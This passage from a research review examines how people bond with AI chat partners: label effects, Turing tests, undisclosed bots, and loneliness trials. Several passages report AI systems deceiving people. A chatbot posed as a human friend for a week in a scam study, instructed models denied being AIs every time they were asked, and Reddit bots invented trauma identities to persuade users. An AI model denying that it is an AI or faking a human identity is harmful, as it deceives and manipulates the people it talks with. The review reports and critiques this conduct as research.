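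| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | About 8 points higher |

The table doesn't establish that conversation removes the penalty for being a machine. In both experiments with talk, the labels were true, so the AI partners behaved differently from the human ones. Anwar and Georgalos had no group that played a human in silence, so we can't tell from their data whether talking closed a gap. Wang and colleagues' always-cooperative AI talked fluently and was still penalized. To find out what talk does, an experiment would have to use the same talking AI under both the human and machine labels.

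### Why a conversation is different from a single message

Part of the disagreement with the previous experiments comes from what participants were asked. Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a reply was, while Folk and colleagues asked how people themselves felt afterwards, and someone can cheer up without deciding whether an AI has feelings. But Ho's participants also reported how understood they felt and how warmly they felt toward the partner, and the label made no difference to those answers either, so the difference in questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

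The partner's responsiveness probably affects bonding more than the label does. Before a conversation starts, the label is most of what someone knows about the partner. Ten minutes later, they also know whether the partner remembered their sister's name and asked a sensible question about her. Reis and Shaver's model, which *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots, implies that the label should lose influence as such responses accumulate. This fits the sales calls, where people reacted more mildly when the disclosure came late. It doesn't fit the silent bots, because players still held the label against them after 50 rounds of evidence. But those bots could only cooperate or defect, so they had no way to show understanding.

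Conversation can also make a human partner more valuable by letting people offer support as well as receive it. In most of these experiments, people talked about their own worry or good news and weren't asked to support the partner. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li says that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Shechtman and Horowitz's students made far fewer friendly remarks to a supposed program than to a supposed person, and Anwar and Georgalos's players reciprocated with humans but not with the AI. If giving is part of bonding, a label should matter more in conversations where both sides have something to ask for, and the experiments that found no label effect mostly didn't include such conversations.

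People have more evidence to check a label against in a live exchange than in one short reply, so they may be less likely to believe a false one. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a game of exchanging descriptions with a partner whose identity the researchers had hidden. Of those with a human partner, 84% thought the partner was human, compared with 12% of those with GPT-5 in its ordinary style. When GPT-5 was instructed to write briefly and use analogies, the figure rose to 59%. So people may start to doubt a "human" label on an ordinary language model within a few turns. They could also come to doubt a false "chatbot" label on a person, which Ho's experiment used. Either kind of doubt would shrink the measured effect of the label.

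People in laboratory studies can rarely walk away from a conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants shared an emotional experience with a partner they knew to be a human or an AI, in a five-minute live chat that they could not end early. Some got the kind of partner they had chosen and others got the opposite. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, though talking to it shifted the preferences of people who had not. Luo and colleagues' customers had not chosen a chatbot and could hang up, which is perhaps the main reason the label had a much larger negative effect there than in any laboratory.

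## Conversations with AI that people are not told about

In most experiments so far, researchers told participants, truthfully or not, whether their chat partner was an AI. Outside the laboratory, an AI can join a forum or a dating app without any label. People may then bond with it because they think it is a person, as Kleinert and colleagues' students did when the researchers labelled an AI as human. Whether that happens depends on whether people can recognize an AI and whether they think to check.

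### Can people tell?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether people exchanging typed messages with a machine can tell it from a human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges chat with one partner for five minutes. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and the chatbot ELIZA 22% of the time. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time, so people looking for machines also mistake many humans for them.

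The two researchers then ran a version closer to Turing's own, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a program, knew that one of them was a machine, and had five minutes to pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, so they did worse than chance at identifying the human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance.

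The models performed this well only when the researchers had them play an introverted young person who knew internet culture. When the models had no character to play, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time and the Meta model 38%. A chatbot in its default style is therefore much easier to spot than one set up to pass as human.

Longer conversations did not help people much in telling AI from humans. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and the Meta model 56% of the time, the same as after five minutes. They picked ELIZA 17% of the time, down from 23%. The extra ten minutes may have helped people recognize a weak program, but not a strong one.

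Most judges made small talk and asked about the other person's day, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick the partner who made typing errors, didn't know something or answered informally. Anyone who sets up a chatbot can instruct it to do all of these things. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus.

These judges were trying to catch a machine, unlike people in ordinary conversations. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday life. They put 786 people into online groups of three and told them they would be working with other participants. In many groups, one or two of the three were AIs with names like Kevin or Stuart. The groups had ten minutes to discuss a survival exercise,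 a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or an idea for a film. The researchers asked people whether each teammate was a human or an AI only after the discussion.

| Teammate | "Human" | "AI" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 56% | 28% | 17% |

The two rows are nearly the same. Of the people who gave a definite answer, 54% were right, and 56% would have been right if they had all answered "human". Age, education, personality and knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to how well people did.

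Asking people whether a teammate was an AI probably caused some of the suspicion, since the question suggests that one might have been. The film task may have added to it, because AI was central to the plot. Still, people mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AIs. If suspicion makes kind words seem hollow, as Rubin and colleagues' results suggest, undisclosed AI could also weaken bonds between people who never encounter it.

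Participants said they were suspicious of teammates who answered quickly, wrote fluently or seemed scripted. But in groups with one AI, speed did not distinguish the AI from the humans, and across all the groups slower replies were, if anything, a sign of an AI. This is probably because the researchers had programmed the AIs to look at the chat only about every 25 seconds and to answer about half the time. Participants were also more likely to suspect teammates with a less conversational style, although the AIs wrote more conversationally than the humans.

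There were better clues in the AIs' language, which had fewer function words (short words such as pronouns and prepositions), a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone, but people rarely keep track of such things while chatting. A statistical model that used cues like these identified the AI in 95% of the groups that had one, compared with the third expected from guessing.

### Do people suspect?

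Yan and colleagues' participants were eventually asked about AI involvement, but with most messages nobody raises the question. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested what people assume by default. They asked 647 American adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or an application from a nanny. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the recruitment notice and instructions did not mention AI.

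After reading the email, some people learned that Alex had written every word, some that Alex had sent an AI's text unchanged, and some that it could be either. A fourth group learned nothing about who wrote it. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. The scores below are in standard deviations, where zero is the average across all the groups.

| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex |
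|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who learned nothing about who wrote the email thought about as well of Alex as people who believed Alex had written it (d = 0.07, not significant). The interval for the difference excludes all but small values.

The penalty for the AI label is very large (d = 1.69), about three times the largest label effect in the experiments on written replies. These readers were judging a person, Alex, who had let a machine do the writing, and one called Alex "lazy and insincere". Someone chatting with a bot is not judging a person for using AI, so the size of this penalty is weak evidence of how people feel toward an AI partner. But the assumption that an unlabelled message comes from a person does apply to chats with AI.

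Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the third group thought it was that an AI had written the email. They treated that group's rating of Alex as a weighted average of the ratings Alex received for writing the email and for using AI. The third group's rating was 0.26 below the rating for writing it, and the other two ratings differ by 1.33, so the implied probability is 0.26 / 1.33, or about 19%.

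They call this overly positive because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison isn't quite fair, since 46% is a share of people, not messages. The average participant had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16% of days, and presumably not for every message on those days, so a guess of 19% may be about right or even a little high. The group that learned nothing made the real mistake by acting as if the probability were zero.

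They repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new kinds of message, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports the same result. The penalty for AI use disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much effort people thought the sender had made and how well they thought the message reflected the sender's feelings. Perry's signal theory would predict this, although the researchers measured these impressions rather than varying them.

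People who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar writes in The Conversation that frequent users were also slightly more forgiving when they learned that an AI had written the text. If familiarity doesn't make people wary, undisclosed AI may continue to pass for human as its use spreads. But the messages in both experiments were imaginary and nobody could reply to them. A real correspondent has more chances to say something that reveals the use of AI.

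### Do people bond?

Yan and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they trusted each teammate on a seven-point scale. Human teammates averaged 5.47 and AI teammates 5.22, a significant difference. The researchers had told half of the AIs to be supportive and half to argue with the group. The supportive ones averaged 5.57, about the same as the humans, and the argumentative ones averaged 4.87. The argumentative AIs account for the whole gap, so it doesn't mean that people sensed something wrong with the machines.

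Ten minutes of teamwork is little time to form a bond. Only one experiment here lasted longer, and it is about fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks before taking their money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could earn the kind of trust that these scams depend on.

Researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers said both partners were people, but one was an AI system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same general plan as the AI, and the conversations stayed platonic.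 Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

At the end of the week, participants rated each partner on questionnaires about trust and connection, with statements such as "I could talk freely to" the partner. The AI scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), connection (p = 0.020) and the average of all the scales (p = 0.007). It also scored higher on reliability, but not significantly (p = 0.076). One participant described the AI as "a very good listener", and another called its company "almost addictive".

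On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. With so few people, this gap could be due to chance. Since everyone got both requests, an exact test should include only those who agreed to one and refused the other. The result is significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

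The difference in trust is better established, but its cause is unclear. Participants sent the AI 70–80% of all their messages. They may have trusted it more because its replies were better, or because it was always available to talk. The human partners were chatting as part of their regular work and may have been less enthusiastic than a friend would be. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have far more practice and are under far more pressure to succeed.

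The researchers told all 22 people that the AI was human, with no comparison group who knew the truth, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust depended on that belief. The participants had also agreed to chat every day, so they weren't free to stop if they lost interest. Within those limits, the experiment extends Kleinert and colleagues' finding about AI replies labeled as human from one scripted session to a week of live conversation.

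Some participants had doubts during the week, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them concluded that it was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer and believed the denial. Asking is a poor safeguard when someone has told the AI to deny being one. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a person, then asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. Every model denied being an AI every time, which legal bans on posing as human are meant to prevent.

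### Learning the truth

Gressel and colleagues told participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which, before revealing the answer. Twenty of the 22 got it right, although nearly all those who had voiced doubts during the week had concluded that the AI was a person. The researchers attributed the correct guesses to hindsight, because people who know that one partner was an AI reinterpret its odd moments as evidence.

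Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, since looking back at the odd moments would help only if they pointed to the right partner. Blind guessing would almost never get 20 out of 22 right. A week of messages evidently held enough clues to tell the two apart, but hardly anyone put them together until the researchers mentioned an AI. The chats in Yan and colleagues' groups also contained clues that people didn't use. A bond with an undisclosed AI may therefore be easy to disrupt, since a friend's remark that "he sounds like a bot" could have the same effect as the researchers' message.

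The researchers also asked participants how much they agreed that they were surprised and that knowing would have changed their responses. After naming the AI, they asked whether chatting with it felt different from chatting with a human. The paper doesn't give the average answers, but it quotes one participant who had briefly suspected that the partner was an AI, then became convinced he was a programmer working from home: "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

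That sounds like shock and perhaps loss, but it doesn't show whether the person still felt any warmth toward the partner. Participants filled in the trust questionnaires before they learned the truth and did not fill them in again.

People often cite Koko, an online service where users send each other emotional support, as evidence that a bond collapses once people learn that AI was involved. In October 2022 Koko let helpers use GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people took part, exchanging some 30,000 messages. In January 2023 the co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone. He added that the support stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write it.

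The tweet caused an outcry because it seemed to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris explained that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said users already knew about the feature, because Koko explained it when they joined and each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". IFLScience reports that critics replied that it was unclear how everyone could have known about the feature if it stopped working once people learned of it.

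If Morris's explanation is right, no users found out afterwards that AI had been involved. The trial would then be evidence that people can rate openly AI-assisted support highly, at least when a human helper has chosen to send it. If the tweet is right as written, it summarizes in one line a reaction that nobody has documented. Neither interpretation shows what happens to a bond when someone learns that AI was involved. Morris and his team found the messages "sterile", but they were running the service and had not asked for support themselves.

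In the University of Zurich case, a great many people did discover that they had been interacting with AI. The researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and give an award to comments that change their mind. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the AI's comments came from dozens of accounts. According to The Decoder, the bots posted 1,783 comments and users did not notice. Some bots claimed a painful past or a particular identity. The invented characters included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

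In a draft paper, the researchers estimated from the awards that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, Live Science reports. They contacted the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about the experiment in April 2025, and Ho (2025) covered the announcement in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The moderators wrote in their post, "We think this was wrong". They also objected that "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

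The users' anger had several possible causes. They had learned that their correspondents were machines, that the bots had falsely claimed to be survivors of assault, and that scientists had experimented on them without consent. Users would also have been outraged if a team of humans had invented the same life stories. No one asked the users who had given a bot an award whether they still found its argument convincing, or whether they felt differently about the person they had imagined. The forum was for arguing, so few of them may have felt close to a bot in the first place.

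The clearest measurements of what happens when people learn late that an AI was involved come from public health messages rather than conversations. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read messages that an AI had written. Readers who were told this at the start found the messages less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they thought no worse of the institution behind them. Readers who were told afterwards trusted the source substantially less and considered it less transparent. Readers who were never told did not suspect an AI.

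In Luo and colleagues' sales calls, a chatbot lost fewer sales by identifying itself late in the call than at the start. This seems to conflict with the health experiment, but Luo and colleagues counted purchases, while the health experiment measured trust in whoever had withheld the information. Someone who learns late that a confidant is an AI could likewise still value the advice but resent not being told sooner.

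Users of an undisclosed AI also don't know of any institution behind it. If they learn the truth, they may blame the AI, the company or the person who set it up, and the effect on the bond could be very different depending on whom they blame. Someone who felt close to "Anna" might still miss her if they blame a scammer for the deception.

Closeness could drop for two reasons when people learn that their chat partner is an AI. The first is the ordinary effect of the AI label, delayed until they learn the truth. Alone, it would lower closeness to about the level people reach with a partner they have always known to be an AI. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, that level was about half a point lower on a nine-step scale than with a partner people believed was human. The second reason is the reaction to being deceived, which could push closeness well below that level and make people regret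 what they had confided. Habit could work in the opposite direction and leave people with more affection for a partner of several months than they would feel for a new chatbot.

No experiment described here separates these possibilities, and there is hardly any measured evidence on whether a bond survives learning that the partner was an AI. Kleinert and colleagues explained the deception by email only after they had finished collecting data, when some participants had last thought of "Anna" weeks before. Yan and colleagues explained it at the end of the session and did not ask for new trust ratings. In both studies, and in Gressel and colleagues', participants could have rated their closeness again with the overlapping circles after the explanation in less than a minute.

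That extra question would show how far closeness fell, but not why. To find out why, researchers would also need a group who had learned an unwelcome truth about a human partner, for example that she had been paid to be friendly and was working from a script. If closeness fell as far in that group, the drop would be due to deception. Any further drop among people who had talked to an AI would be due to the partner being an AI.

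## Trials in which everyone knows the partner is an AI

Most people who open ChatGPT or a companion app know that they are talking to software. Everyone in the studies below also knew, because the researchers told them or because they chose the chatbot themselves. These studies can show how close people feel to a partner they know is an AI, what makes them feel closer, and whether anything changes in the rest of their lives. They can't measure the effect of the AI label itself, because they have no comparison group who believed the partner was a person.

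### What makes people feel close to a known AI

*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two Italian experiments by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva. In one, 163 people chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The researchers instructed some copies to be warm and empathetic and others to be factual and unemotional, and left the rest on the default setting. People felt closer to the warm chatbot than to the other two, thought it more capable of emotion, and reported a stronger sense of belonging after talking to it. The default chatbot scored about the same as the factual one.

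Unlike the label experiments, Telari and colleagues' experiment varied what the partner said, and everyone knew it was an AI. How close people felt still changed with the words, so knowing that a partner is an AI evidently doesn't stop people from responding to how it talks. But the experiment compared only chatbots, so it can't show whether people felt as close to the warm one as they would have to a kind stranger.

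The other experiment, with 158 people, also varied the chatbot's questions between small talk and personal ones adapted from an exercise for creating intimacy between strangers. The chatbot's warmth still mattered most. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who revealed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it that way felt closer to it. Reis and Shaver's model describes the same sequence between two people. It may also explain why personal questions brought no extra closeness among Kleinert and colleagues' students who read human replies, since those replies never responded to anything.

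The last step in the sequence is the least certain because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style but not the feeling of being understood. Someone who simply enjoyed the chat may have rated both responsiveness and closeness highly.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's manner in finer steps. Each of 115 people, mostly of student age, had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot they knew was an AI. The researchers varied its warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and for the rest they varied how well it identified the person's feelings and how far it claimed to share them.

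Warmth made the chatbot seem closer and more human, while trust depended mostly on competence. On a seven-point scale, people trusted the most competent version 2.3 points more than the least competent one, but the warmest version only 0.6 points more than the coldest. Most of the gains came between the lowest and middle settings, so the warmest version did little better than the moderately warm one.

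A chatbot that claimed to share people's feelings seemed more human to them (by 0.49 points) and more like themselves (by 0.34), but no more trustworthy. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research discounted shared feeling and care when the reply came from an AI. Both results can be true if people value "My heart aches for you" less from an AI than from a person, but more than a reply that expresses no feeling.

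Kadambi and colleagues' results only weakly support the claim in their abstract that personal topics, such as relationship advice, amplified the effects. Topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between any two topics remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### A chatbot with the user's own personality

People tend to like others who resemble them. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is also true of AI. In their main experiment, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire. The researchers used each person's answers to instruct GPT-4.1 to play two characters, one with the person's own scores on five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, and one with the opposite scores. A sociable, kind participant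 would meet one sociable, kind chatbot and one that was withdrawn and disagreeable.

Participants chatted in random order with two chatbots, one that shared their personality and one with the opposite personality, and rated each on six statements, such as "I felt that they understood me". They felt more affinity with the one that shared their personality (d = 0.57), and 64% rated it higher. This d is not directly comparable with the label effects in earlier experiments, because it divides the average difference between the two ratings by how much that difference varied across participants.

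The chatbots that matched their users may also have been more pleasant to talk to. Most people describe themselves as fairly pleasant, so chatbots with the opposite personality tend to be unpleasant. The matching chatbots wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Agreeable and extraverted people preferred matching chatbots most strongly, and their opposites were presumably the hardest to like.

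An earlier experiment by the same team is better evidence that similarity helps. In it, 89 people talked to an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. On a scale from −2 to 2, the calm one averaged 0.61 and the anxious one −0.20, but more anxious participants tended to like the anxious one more (a correlation of 0.30). In another experiment, extraverts liked an extraverted chatbot more than introverts did, but introverts didn't like an introverted one more than extraverts did. Similarity seems to help a little, though not for every trait.

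The researchers' introduction to the task makes the ratings harder to interpret. They told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. They also named the chatbots Pat and Alex and instructed them never to reveal that they were AIs. A participant could know that Pat was an AI and still answer as if rating a person, which would hide any reluctance to feel close to a machine.

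### Choosing a human, preferring the AI's words

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht asked participants to imagine a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, participants chose between two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", then read and rated a reply from the deck they chose.

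| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Choices that went to a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |

In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI would respond to each, knowing that they would later get real replies to two of them. According to Michael Inzlicht's website, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time across all four studies. People preferred to hear from a human, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls this preference a paradox.

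In the first study, people mildly preferred the human, picking it on average about 11 times out of 20. About 61% of people picked the human more often than the AI, 25% picked the AI more often, and the rest split their choices evenly. Because neither choice required giving anything up, people may have tried both decks out of curiosity, whatever they would do after a real bereavement. In Rubin and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants who wanted a human reply had to wait for it, and some were willing to.

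The AI's lead in ratings shrank by about three-quarters when better writers supplied the human replies. Some of the lead may also come from people choosing between the AI and human decks, because they rated only replies from the deck they had picked. If people picked the AI when they wanted something an AI does well, that would raise its ratings. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI replies with the same person's ratings of human replies, which controls for differences between people but not between occasions.

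Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the second study, even though they knew a program had written them. As Perry's signal theory would predict, each extra point of perceived effort went with a larger increase in empathy for human replies (1.00 points) than for AI ones (0.59). The increase for AI replies is still large if a program's effort signals no commitment. Perhaps participants were using "effort" to mean how detailed a reply was.

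### Getting the partner one asked for, or the other one

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Yaoxi Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. To separate the effect of this preference from the effect of the partner, the researchers then assigned people to an AI or a human at random, regardless of their answer, and told them truthfully which it was. Each pair talked by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in autumn 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, and it had the same instructions to be supportive as the human listeners.

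Most people chose the AI (70% in one experiment and 63% in the other), the reverse of what Wenger and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger made people think more about being judged than a single written reply did. Participants' expectations support this. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a stranger, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale, and almost as supportive. Those who chose a human expected the stranger to be far more supportive than the AI, by 2.24 points, and no more judgemental. Fear of judgement therefore seems to draw some people to an AI but not others.

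After exclusions, 944 people had described their experience to either an AI or a human. Those who chose the AI and got it gave the highest ratings. They rated their conversation 0.72 points higher on empathy and 1.22 points higher on satisfaction than people who chose the AI but got a human. Their ratings were also higher than those of people who chose a human and got one, by about the same margins.

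People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than other participants rated a human partner's, though they were slightly more satisfied (by about half a point). The AI lost its lead in empathy among these people but did no worse than a human stranger. This matters because many people who turn to a chatbot would have preferred a person but couldn't find one.

The AI behaved much the same toward people who had wanted an AI and people who hadn't, and the difference between the groups lay in how they took its messages. When the researchers had a language model grade the messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups.

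Shi and colleagues interpret this as an effect of choice, but getting the partner they wanted can't fully explain it, because people who asked for a human and got one were no happier than people who got a human against their wishes. More likely, the people who asked for an AI already thought well of AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's data on Bing fit that explanation, since the AI label did little harm among people who liked Bing. Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but not the preference, so they can't separate the effect of getting one's choice from the effect of already liking AI.

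The human listeners were paid strangers and wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. People who described their troubles to the AI also wrote more, about 29 words per message compared with 21 for those who talked to a human. Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI label made people write slightly less, but in their study the partner's answers were the same whatever participants wrote. A partner that always replies fully and attentively may increase how much people write by more than the label reduces it.

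### Does talking to an AI make people want to do it again?

Afterwards, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would share their next emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers conclude that five minutes with one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again.

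Judging by the reported group sizes, most of the gap came from the people who talked to a human. Of those 415 people, 258 (62.2%) had wanted an AI at the start, and that share fell by about 17 points. Of the 529 who talked to the AI, 358 (67.7%) had wanted an AI at the start, and that share rose by only about 2 points. These figures are rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two occasions and some people switched in each direction. But on balance, talking to a human did more to win people over to humans than talking to an AI did to win them over to AI.

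One reason may be that people had been too afraid of strangers. After the chat, they rated their human partner 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. But those who had asked for a human rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had hoped. People rated the AI 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgemental than they had expected.

Shi and colleagues then looked at a longer period, in a trial conducted with OpenAI. People used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick more than one answer.

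| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose an AI, start → end | Would choose a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Members of the non-personal group, the control, used ChatGPT just as often, but their preferences barely moved. Familiarity with the program therefore doesn't explain the shift, though talking about oneself seems to. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but the open group's fall was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

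After a month, 72% of the personal group would still choose a human. The shift is also in what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whom they actually called. The analysis included only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who kept up with the daily tasks. If people who disliked the chats were more likely to drop out, the average shift would be smaller in the general population.

People whose ChatGPT validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end and less likely to choose a human. The chatbot's warmth may not have caused these choices, because people who are starting to like a chatbot probably tell it more about their feelings, which gives it more to be empathetic about.

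### Feeling close during a chat and being less lonely afterwards

People can grow more attached over several weeks to a chatbot they know is an AI, at least with current models. Guingrich and Graziano, whose own trial is described below, summarise two earlier studies. In the 2021 study, 118 people had seven short chats over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates today's language models. Over time they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and they did not come to see it as a friend. In the 2025 study, 89 people used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for social and emotional conversations over five weeks. They became more attached, though not more dependent.

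People can become attached to a chatbot without becoming less lonely, because loneliness depends on their whole social life. Researchers may measure better mood after each chat but unchanged or greater loneliness at the end of the month.

Researchers who question people right after a chat tend to find a benefit. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested chatbots with different instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. A helpful chatbot without the empathy brought a small improvement, and a useless one brought none. The useless chatbot was the control, and its result shows that the relief came from what the AI wrote, not merely from 15 minutes of typing. People who talked to the empathetic chatbot every day for a week also reported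 feeling less lonely.

Three randomised trials compared daily chats with something else and measured loneliness at the end of two to four weeks. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran the trial in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. The other two are by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, and by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*

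| Trial | People and length | What the others did | Loneliness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 14 days | Wrote a sentence a day, or texted another student | Chatbot no better than the sentence; lower with another student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Played word games | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 28 days | Carried on as usual | Higher with AI |

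### A chatbot, a classmate or a diary

Li and colleagues recruited students in their first semester, when many are lonely, and randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities on the messaging app Discord. Some chatted with "Sam", an AI the researchers built to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

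New students may become less lonely as they settle in, so the journal group provides a baseline for that change and for the effect of a small daily habit. The chatbot did not detectably reduce loneliness beyond this baseline. It did improve mood, however. UBC reports that students in the same trial felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal.

If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of their final scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, also warns that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

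The student partners differed from Sam in much more than being human. They were living through the same first term, might have become friends and could need support in return. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, yet students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Those with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the trial. None of this shows how much of the difference came from knowing that Sam was an AI. Testing that would have required another group who texted Sam believing that Sam was a student.

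### Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day with either the companion app Replika or word games such as Wordle. The games take up the same time alone with a screen, so any difference should come from the conversation. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, scores on a social health questionnaire, or how people thought the daily task had affected their relationships. With 155 people finishing, the trial could reliably detect a medium effect but not a small one.

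The researchers then looked for differences within the Replika group. People who began with a stronger wish for company saw more human qualities in the chatbot, and people who saw more human qualities in it said that it had affected their relationships more. Anthropomorphism statistically mediated the link between wanting company and reporting an effect on relationships. The two steps had strengths of 0.54 and 0.30, which multiply to about 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29. People who saw more human qualities in the chatbot also tended to rate its effect as more helpful. People's initial loneliness made no difference to how human the chatbot seemed.

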